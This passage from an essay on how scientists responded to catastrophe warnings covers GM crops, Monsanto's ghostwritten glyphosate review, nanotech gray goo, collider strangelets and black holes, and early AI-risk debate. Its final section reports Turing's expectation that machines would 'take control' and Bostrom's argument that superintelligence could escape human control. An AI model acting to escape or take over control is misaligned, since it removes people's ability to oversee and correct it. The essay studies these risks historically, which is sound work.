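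In Pew Research Center surveys published in January 2015, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society, said GM food was generally safe to eat, but only 37 percent of American adults agreed. The gap was wider than on any other subject in the surveys, including climate change. About two-thirds of the adults thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects, so many doubted how much scientists knew rather than rejecting a consensus they knew about.

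Later Pew surveys do not suggest that the public came to see GM food as safe. The share of Americans who thought GM food worse for health than other food rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 49 percent in 2018. In surveys of 20 countries and territories published in 2020, a median of 48 percent called GM food unsafe and 13 percent called it safe. Interviewers in the 20 places offered "don't know enough" as an answer, and many people chose it, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2015.

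### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a clean safety record does not answer someone who fears a harm that would happen only once. Nassim Taleb, the first author, is a former trader known for his writing on rare and extreme events. He and his coauthors use "ruin" to mean a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses his last dollar and can't keep playing.

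Like other opponents of GM crops, Taleb and his coauthors argue that small chances of disaster accumulate. If each exposure carries the same independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)^n. With a one-in-a-thousand risk per exposure, the chance of surviving 1,000 exposures is about 37 percent. With a one-in-ten-thousand risk, the chance of survival falls to half after about 6,900 exposures. They also treat ruin as an infinite harm, because it destroys all of the future. Any chance of ruin above zero then outweighs any finite benefit, so they would require near-certainty about safety before anyone proceeds.

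They do not apply this rule to everything. A nuclear accident does its damage in a limited area, so they would judge small-scale nuclear power by ordinary costs and benefits. They give several reasons for treating GM crops differently:

- GM plants can breed with wild relatives, after which nobody can recall the new genes.
- A few crops reach almost everyone. In 2014 about 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of soybeans were GM.
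- Traditional breeders make changes locally and gradually, so a harmful variety dies out before it spreads. Genetic engineers can put an untested combination of genes into a large share of the world's fields within a few years.

The formula is correct, and the dispute is about p. If a GM crop has no way of causing ruin, p is zero and the chance of survival stays at 100 percent however many crops people plant. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are practically zero, since the earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but they don't think the risk from GM crops is one of them.

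Critics of Nassim Taleb's group dispute its warning that GM crops could bring ruin. In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), the neurologist Steven Novella argues that invasive species are much riskier than GM crops, and that even an ecosystem devastated by invaders settles into a new balance instead of collapsing. The risk writer David Ropeik says none of the studies the group cites points to ruin on the scale it describes, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*.

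Taleb's group would reply, correctly, that evidence of ruin always comes too late. But they still need to explain how a herbicide-tolerant soybean could end civilization, and they describe only general features of the risk. They compare biologists who demand expertise in genetics to carpenters who think that building roulette tables qualifies them to judge the odds, a comparison the statistician Andrew Gelman liked (Gelman 2015). But the odds at roulette depend on how many slots the wheel has, so someone has to inspect it, and for GM crops that job falls to biologists.

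The formula also assumes that the risk from each exposure is independent, but much of the doubt about GM crops is about whether they can cause ruin at all. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that they can, and that p is 0.001 if so. The chance of surviving 1,000 exposures is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.37, or about 99.4 percent, rather than 37 percent. Ruin is no longer inevitable, but a 0.6 percent chance of it would still be alarming, so this doesn't refute the argument.

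The other main objection is that the rule forbids too much. If ruin counts as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is enough to forbid an action, just as a one-in-ten chance is. Novella says he would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the earth in return for cheap fusion power. Sunstein's objection that restrictions can do harm also applies, since farmers without GM crops may need more land or more toxic pesticides. If the harm from either could conceivably end in ruin, the rule also forbids banning GM crops.

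Taleb's group dismisses the argument that GM crops are needed to prevent famine, likening it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, but that comparison assumes that the crops carry a risk of catastrophe. Their best point is that planting the same few varieties everywhere makes the food supply vulnerable to a single disease, though this applies equally to conventional crops. They also contrast genetic engineering with slow, local selection, but that contrast applies to modern conventional breeding too, since breeders spread new varieties around the world quickly and some have used radiation to create random mutations.

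### Do industry ties change the results?

Taleb and his coauthors also distrusted Monsanto's safety assurances because they thought its executives had reason to care more about quarterly profits than about long-term harm. Two research teams have tested whether studies with industry ties tend to report more favorable results.

Diels, Cunha and colleagues, in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (2011), searched two databases for studies of the health risks or nutritional value of GM food and feed. Two of the researchers classified each study's conclusions, while a third, who did not see those classifications, recorded who had funded the study and where its authors worked. Of the 94 studies they analyzed, 80 were favorable to the product, 12 unfavorable and two neutral.

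All 41 studies with an author from a company that stood to gain were favorable, compared with 39 of the 51 other studies with a clear result. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Industry funding by itself was not associated with favorable results, but only six studies had a declared funder with a stake in the result, too few to show much. About half of the 94 studies, including most of those with an industry author, did not declare their funding.

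This is good evidence that industry affiliation and favorable findings go together, but it does not show that the industry's scientists got the answer wrong. Companies may test their most promising products, decline to publish bad results, or design studies that are unlikely to find harm. The published results would be a fair guide to the products tested only in the first case. Of the 35 studies with a clear result and no conflict of interest, 27 were favorable too. Some of the unfavorable ones found poorer nutrition rather than any danger.

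Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, examined a larger set of articles, which covered how well Bt crops control pests and how long that control lasts, not health. Of the 579 articles for which they could determine whether a conflict of interest existed, 40 percent had an author from a GM crop company or funding from such a company.

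| Articles with results favorable to the companies | With a conflict of interest | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| On how well Bt crops control pests | 81 of 117 (69%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| On how long the control lasts | 42 of 112 (38%) | 69 of 245 (28%) |
| All | 123 of 229 (54%) | 126 of 350 (36%) |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of subject. Scientists with industry ties more often studied how well the crops work, which usually gives favorable results, than how soon pests become resistant. A company can influence a body of research in this way even if every study is honest. But among articles on the same subject, those with conflicts of interest also reported favorable results more often, and this accounted for more of the difference than the choice of subject did.

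Even that gap may not be bias, because a study's results can affect whether a company is named on it. Guillemaud and colleagues point out that a company may prefer not to appear as the sponsor of a disappointing study, and that academics may invite company scientists to be coauthors once the results look good. *Does the growing of Bt maize change abundance or ecological function*, a systematic review of field data, found the opposite pattern. Data to which companies had contributed showed fewer invertebrates in Bt maize, a result unfavorable to sellers, although two articles supplied more than half of the records.

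None of these counts include studies that nobody was able to do. Diels and his coauthors note that seed companies' technology agreements could let them prohibit research on a GM crop even after it was on sale. Guillemaud's team proposes that companies, governments and campaign groups pay into a common fund, from which an independent agency would choose the projects. That would address both the choice of topics and the pressure on individual scientists, though companies would still pay for testing their own products.

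### The Monsanto documents

The clearest evidence of misconduct by a GM company concerns the herbicide Roundup. Monsanto introduced it in 1974, two decades before GM crops came to market, and people also use it where no GM crops grow. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* which concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, posed no health risk to humans. They thanked Monsanto scientists for their help but did not list any as authors.

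Lawsuits by people who blamed Roundup for their cancers made internal Monsanto emails public in 2017. In one from February 2015, an employee proposed saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, so that outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way, as quoted in California Insider's *Journal retracts paper often cited in saying Roundup ingredient glyphosate is safe*.

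The review nevertheless stayed in the literature for eight more years, and New Zealand's health authorities cited it in guidance as late as 2024. Two researchers asked the journal to retract it in July 2025 and were concerned to find that nobody had asked before, according to the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. The journal retracted it that November. Its stated reasons, as listed by the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026), are more cautious than the email. They include that the authors may have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto and that it is unclear which parts the company's employees wrote.

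Some toxicologists think the retraction was a mistake. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, July 2026) called on the journal to reverse the retraction. But readers were entitled to know who had written a safety review, whether or not its conclusions were correct.

The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while EFSA found it unlikely to pose a cancer risk. The findings differ partly because the cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators estimate the risk at the doses people receive. The US Environmental Protection Agency told The New Lede that its new assessment would not rely on the retracted paper and that it was reviewing more than 6,000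 other studies (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

The case for the safety of GM food never depended on that paper. Someone who distrusts Monsanto can discard every study with an industry author and still have the livestock records, the comparison of disease rates in North America and Europe, the EU's two-year rat trial and most of the studies without conflicts of interest that Diels found. Monsanto's ghostwriting is a good reason to ignore its assurances about its products and to ask which studies of the next GM crop it has paid for, written or prevented, but it is no reason to think that the crops people have been eating since the 1990s are dangerous.

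## Nanotechnology and particle colliders, 1999 to 2010

While Europeans were turning against GM crops, scientists in two other fields had to answer fears that their work could destroy the Earth. Nanotechnology researchers, who build materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, faced warnings about tiny machines that copy themselves without limit. Physicists who collide atomic nuclei faced warnings about black holes and an exotic form of matter. Both groups depended on large public budgets.

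### Assemblers and gray goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT, described molecular assemblers, devices that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler, so a device too small to see could multiply until there were enough copies to make things people can use.

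An accident could spread in the same way. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" tougher than real ones might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days," a scenario nanotechnology enthusiasts called "gray goo." A replicator that weighs as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would need roughly 100 doublings to match the mass of all living things. At one doubling every 20 minutes, the pace of fast-growing bacteria, that would take about 33 hours. Real bacteria run out of food long before that. The danger therefore depends on whether anyone could build a replicator that feeds itself in the wild better than living things do.

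Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide audience in *Wired* with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that a bomb explodes only once, while robots, engineered organisms and nanobots can copy themselves. He added that they would not require rare materials or large facilities, so small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.

Joy had read Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists had convinced him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him that electronic components made of single molecules had become practical. This was thin evidence for assemblers, because such components do not build anything. Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not happen in that time.

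### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world", as quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He gave two reasons:

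- **Fat fingers.** An atom in a chemical reaction interacts with many neighbors, so an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each one. The fingers are themselves made of atoms, and they would not all fit into such a small space.
- **Sticky fingers.** The atom would bond to the finger that was moving it, and the finger could not let go.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. That December the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter and three more in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms are bonded together and don't need to be held one by one. Enzymes and ribosomes, molecular machines in living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

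Smalley then changed his objection, arguing that an assembler that worked like an enzyme would need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon crystals. If the assembler worked without water, he said, Drexler had to explain chemistry that nobody knew how to do. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring molecules together, and careful positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart molecules that should not meet. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than a few reactions would work reliably.

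Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley had refuted a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, since chemists make semiconductors and many other materials without water. In 2004 Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse that claim, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Drexler had cofounded the institute to prepare society for such technologies.

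Smalley asked a good question about how many reactions would work, however, and Drexler answered it with theory and computer models. He had no experiment that showed an assembler working, and nobody has built one since. The evidence supported the claim that nobody knew how to make an assembler, but not that making one was impossible.

By then Drexler had moved away from the kind of design that raised fears of gray goo, and described desktop factories without "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". These factories would need a supply of prepared chemicals, so they could not consume the biosphere by accident, though someone could use them to make weapons. Smalley was still responding to the original fear. He had just read 30 essays by students at Houston schools, many of whom worried about nanobots spreading around the world, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our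 children."

### Did Smalley want to protect funding?

Smalley had spent a decade promoting a national program of nanotechnology research. The United States began one in 2000, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and Congress put it into law in December 2003. Drexler's supporters had expected the law to order a study of whether his proposals were feasible, but it ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly" (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 7506*).

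In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as soap molecules do in a bubble. Chemists could already make some materials this way, and the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* compared the study to one on whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) complained that the law left out molecular manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for building things with assemblers. It urged readers to lobby Congress.

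Drexler suggested that Smalley feared for the field's funding. As evidence, he quoted Smalley as saying that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the national program should go forward, so Smalley did connect the warnings with support for research. Drexler had interests of his own, since he led an institute devoted to his ideas and wanted the government to pay for a large engineering effort.

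There is also good evidence that many scientists simply thought the idea was unsound. Around 1990, physicists persuaded Joy that it might not work, years before there was a national program to protect. Smalley argued in detail about chemistry, where other experts could catch his mistakes, and he credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his work in nanotechnology.

Most likely, Smalley sincerely thought assemblers were impossible, and worry about funding made him say so in public and in such absolute terms. The missing study is more suspicious than his letters. Drexler had asked for an independent review, which would have cost little compared with the program, and a confident skeptic had no reason to fear one. But the complaints about the law come from Drexler's allies, and the study's absence does not show who changed the bill or why.

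In 2006, the National Research Council found self-assembly feasible for simple devices and materials, but said nobody had demonstrated it for complex ones, where errors become more likely. The council also wanted experiments on Drexler's approach, according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. This was a sensible answer that did not require anyone to accept or rule out assemblers in advance.

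### Nanoparticles and the fear of another GM dispute

Leaders in nanotechnology took its more ordinary hazards seriously, partly because they had watched the public turn against GM crops and worried about a similar reaction. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired a US government working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology, and a coauthor describe this worry in The Conversation. Campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth disputed assurances that nanotechnology was safe, and extremists targeted researchers with bombs.

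The ordinary concern was about very small particles. Halving a particle's diameter doubles its surface area per gram, so a material that is harmless in bulk may react differently as a fine powder. Small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones can't. In 2008 Craig Poland, Maynard and others reported in *Nature Nanotechnology* that long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in mice similar to that caused by asbestos. Scientists could study this danger without settling whether assemblers were possible.

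The 2003 law also required a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly. Federal money paid for research centers that brought campaigners, social scientists and members of the public into the discussion. Maynard and his coauthor think this work helped the field thrive, and they recommend that AI developers consult outsiders early and often. They argue that people who do not understand the details of a technology can often understand its implications. When they wrote, the White House was giving priority to the chief executives of AI companies, and Senate hearings favored technical experts.

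This is good advice, but the success of nanotechnology is weak evidence for it. Nanotechnology reached many people inside computer chips, whose benefits they could see, and it had no trigger event comparable to mad cow disease. Maynard also helped run the effort he praises. Public engagement may have prevented a backlash, but a large one may have been unlikely anyway.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

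In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he called the production of particles known as strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" (quoted in *The Black Hole Case*, 2009). He said a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but his comments brought a surge of questions from the media, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

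Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains strange quarks and might be more stable than a nucleus. If it had a positive charge, it would collect electrons and be as harmless as an atom. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) estimated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the Earth might end up as a ball about 100 meters in radius.

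Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. The revised version of their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, finds that gravity in the collisions would be about 10²² times too weak to make a black hole. A strangelet disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough, those lumps were negatively charged, and the collider made one. The physicists thought each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold compared with the fireball of a collision, so one would be very unlikely to form there.

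### What the Moon and the stars can show

The physicists also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist.

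This comparison has a weakness. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so a strangelet would fly off at high speed and probably break up against other nuclei. At RHIC, two nuclei meet head-on, and a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that only one lunar strangelet in a million would survive. But if collisions make only slow strangelets, the Moon's survival is not evidence that RHIC is safe.

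Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on, and any slow strangelets they made would drift into the gas that forms new stars and later destroy those stars in explosions that resemble supernovas. Astronomers do not see enough supernovas for this to be common, so the chance of making a slow strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. For RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, the chance of making one is therefore below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million.

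This argument has a gap too. It fails if strangelets last long enough to start growing on Earth but decay before they reach a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined such loopholes and noted that they do not affect the theoretical reasons for thinking the collider safe. Jaffe and colleagues based their case on theory.

### Kent's 120 deaths

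Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to the way both groups had first presented their limits. The calculation in Kent (2003), *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, is simple. A chance of 2 in 100 million of killing 6 billion people gives

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

The same calculation for every limit shows how much depends on the assumptions:

| Evidence used | Highest risk it allows over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
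|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at an older accelerator's energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars: heavy nuclei colliding in space | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, at the older energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |

AI Impacts writes the limit of 10⁻⁵ in words as "one in ten thousand", which is ten times too high.

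These numbers are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. But he asked whether anyone would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. If nobody would, a limit of 2 in 100 million is not reassuring by itself. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who calculated that limit, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent had the better argument, because insurers and safety regulators routinely weigh the size of a loss as well as its probability.

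De Rújula's group had also written that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At the highest risk their limit allowed, RHIC would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet over that time, with about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. The first version of the Brookhaven report made a similar mistake when it called limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the physicists withdrew the phrase and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

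Kent proposed a far stricter standard. Under British rules on nuclear waste, a risk of killing about five people would be unacceptable above one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations. Such a strict limit might stop useful research, and Kent accepted that the benefits of science could justify some risk. But he pointed out that nobody had defended RHIC on those grounds, and the public had heard that the risk was negligible.

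### When the safety argument may be wrong

There is a further difficulty with very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

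Physicists sometimes make serious mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. If each of the about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one error.

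In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the arguments that colliders were safe. Only people whose planet has survived can observe that it has, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Kent later corrected one of his published figures, which was twice what it should have been.

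The weak point in the formula is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. That chance could still be tiny, because a mistake in the argument does not itself create a strangelet. If it were one in a billion, the correction in the example would add almost nothing. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what number to use for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine that CERN was about to start near Geneva. Their argument therefore shows that an extremely small risk estimate deserves little trust, but not that the real risk is high.

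The correction is much smaller when the estimated risk is large, as it is for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". For someone almost certain of disaster, any doubt about the argument lowers the estimate instead of raising it.

### Black holes at CERN

Ord and colleagues recommend having several independent arguments, so that a mistake in one does not destroy the whole case. CERN's physicists took this approach with black holes. Some theories with extra dimensions of space suggested that the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost immediately through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed that process.

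In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano considered what would happen if colliders made black holes that did not decay. Cosmic rays would have been making stable black holes too. Those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. Black holes without a charge could pass straight through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap them. In theories where a black hole could destroy the Earth quickly, it would also destroy such stars quickly, yet astronomers see many old ones. In other theories, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first.

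This is much stronger than a single calculation, because a disaster would require several separate parts of physics to be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Even this evidence doesn't justify a figure that low, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Ord and colleagues thought the LHC needed further study by people from several disciplines before it started. It went ahead, and neither collider has produced a detectable strangelet or black hole.

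### Which response deserved more trust

The collider physicists gave outsiders better reason to trust them about the danger of catastrophe. They published their assumptions and calculations, so Kent could check them, and they corrected the report when he found mistakes. CERN helped to fund his work. In nanotechnology, readers had to choose between two experts, Smalley and Drexler, who disagreed about chemistry, and the review that Drexler wanted came only later and in a limited form. Nanotechnology's leaders did better with ordinary hazards, where they paid for toxicity research and invited outsiders to take part.

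The physicists had an easier task, because something close to their experiments had already happened in nature. Their procedure also had serious faults. Brookhaven's director chose the reviewers, and one of them was the physicist whose remark had started the scare. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's assessment, had five authors, four of whom worked at CERN. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the original report, with its "comfortable margin of error". As far as Kent knew, the laboratory had never asked the government to approve the experiment again on the basis of the corrected version.

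Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help agree on an acceptable risk long before it began. Part of this has since happened, as Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, studied the safety of a collider far more powerful than the LHC while that collider was still only a plan. Ord and colleagues also suggested appointing a "red team" to make the strongest case that an experiment is dangerous. This would have been especially useful at Brookhaven, where an outsider had to point out that a 1-in-10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth was not comfortable.

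## How AI researchers answered warnings about their own field, 1951 to 2026

Warnings about AI began before anyone had a thinking machine to examine, whereas the physicists at Brookhaven and CERN had to answer fears about machines that were about to start. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out much of the theory behind computers, said in a lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, he added, "we should have to expect the machines to take control." In a BBC talk that May he considered turning off the machines' power at strategic moments, but thought people would feel humbled even if this worked.

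Turing expected resistance, and in 1950 he had listed objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope that machines cannot think. He thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) still lists this objection among the reasons people give for dismissing AI risk.

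Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who studied automatic control, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to intervene. Designers would therefore have to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." One of his examples was a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. This was a poor answer, because a machine with a badly stated purpose can do harm without having a will, and Samuel himself had not foreseen the moves that beat him.

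The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added a new argument in 1965. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But he opened his article by saying that human survival depended on building one soon.

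These warnings led to little research, mainly because researchers had nothing to study. Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA could test their concerns by feeding bacteria to mice. In 1965 the hard problem was getting a computer to do anything intelligent at all, and none of Turing, Wiener and Good had proposed an experiment.

### Failed promises

Researchers were more willing to make optimistic predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997.

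Funders lost patience with AI research. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and most of its funding disappeared. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had achieved the impact its researchers had promised. Britain then stopped supporting the field at all but a few universities. Funding collapsed again in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that imitated specialists by following hand-written rules.

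Researchers call these periods "AI winters". According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the winters gave the field a bad reputation for futuristic promises, and academics responded by valuing rigorous results over predictions. That was a healthy reaction to overselling, but it also made warnings hard to accept, because anyone who warns about superintelligent machines assumes that AI will succeed spectacularly. This sounded like more overselling to researchers who had lived through a winter. They could lose a grant for predicting too much, but faced no penalty for ignoring a distant danger.

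In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of AI researchers to consider the field's long-term future. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which Horvitz chose because the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA was held there. In the summary that Yampolskiy quotes, the panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems."

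In 2009 no program could reliably recognize a cat in a photograph, so it was reasonable to doubt that radical outcomes were near. But the panel's advice was not fully consistent. It recommended more research on verifying the behavior of complex systems, but it also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, before anyone had done that research.

### Too distant to worry about

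In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that machines far more capable than people could escape human control, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave similar warnings. These warnings pushed AI researchers to answer in public. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

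Stuart Russell, coauthor of the field's standard textbook, replied that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He preferred to compare AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there (quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, *AI Risk Skepticism*, 2023).

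Michael Littman, a computer scientist, made Ng's point better, comparing the design of specific safeguards for an unknown technology to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars." He was partly right, because much early safety theory concerned programs that maximize an explicit numerical goal, and today's chatbots do not work that way. But in 2017, partly as safety research, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on people's judgments of which behavior they preferred. Companies later used this method to make chatbots follow instructions.

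Many researchers accepted that the problem was real but agreed with Ng about priorities. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 70 percent of those who read an excerpt of Russell's argument thought it identified an at least moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

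Russell compared these colleagues with nuclear physicists. In a 2014 essay he recalled that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the day after Rutherford's "moonshine" speech. Russell wrote that the gap between an expert's denial and the idea that overturns it may last hours rather than centuries. The comparison exaggerates the speed, since Szilard's idea was unworkable until the discovery of fission more than five years later. Russell also picked an expert who turned out to be wrong, and Simon's promises show that experts sometimes expect progress too soon. Still, Russell needed to show only that an expert's doubt does not guarantee a long wait, and five years is a short time to prepare for a new weapon.

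Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were further off. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results don't measure danger, but they greatly weaken Ng's argument that the problem is too far away to think about.

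### Most experts disagree

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. He had asked 193 fellows of the AAAI when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 had answered. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni concluded that 92.5 percent of respondents saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

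The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. A respondent who expected it in 30 years and was terrified of it would have counted among the 92.5 percent. They also pointed to an earlier survey in which more than half of respondents saw a substantial chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. Dafoe and Russell were right, and Etzioni's results do not support the headline.

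Yampolskiy says that most AI researchers are the wrong experts on AI risk, just as someone who knows all about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. This is partly true, but he then measures "denial" against the consensus of the AI safety community. People usually join that community because they are already worried, so its agreement is weak evidence that the worry is justified.

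### No dangerous drives

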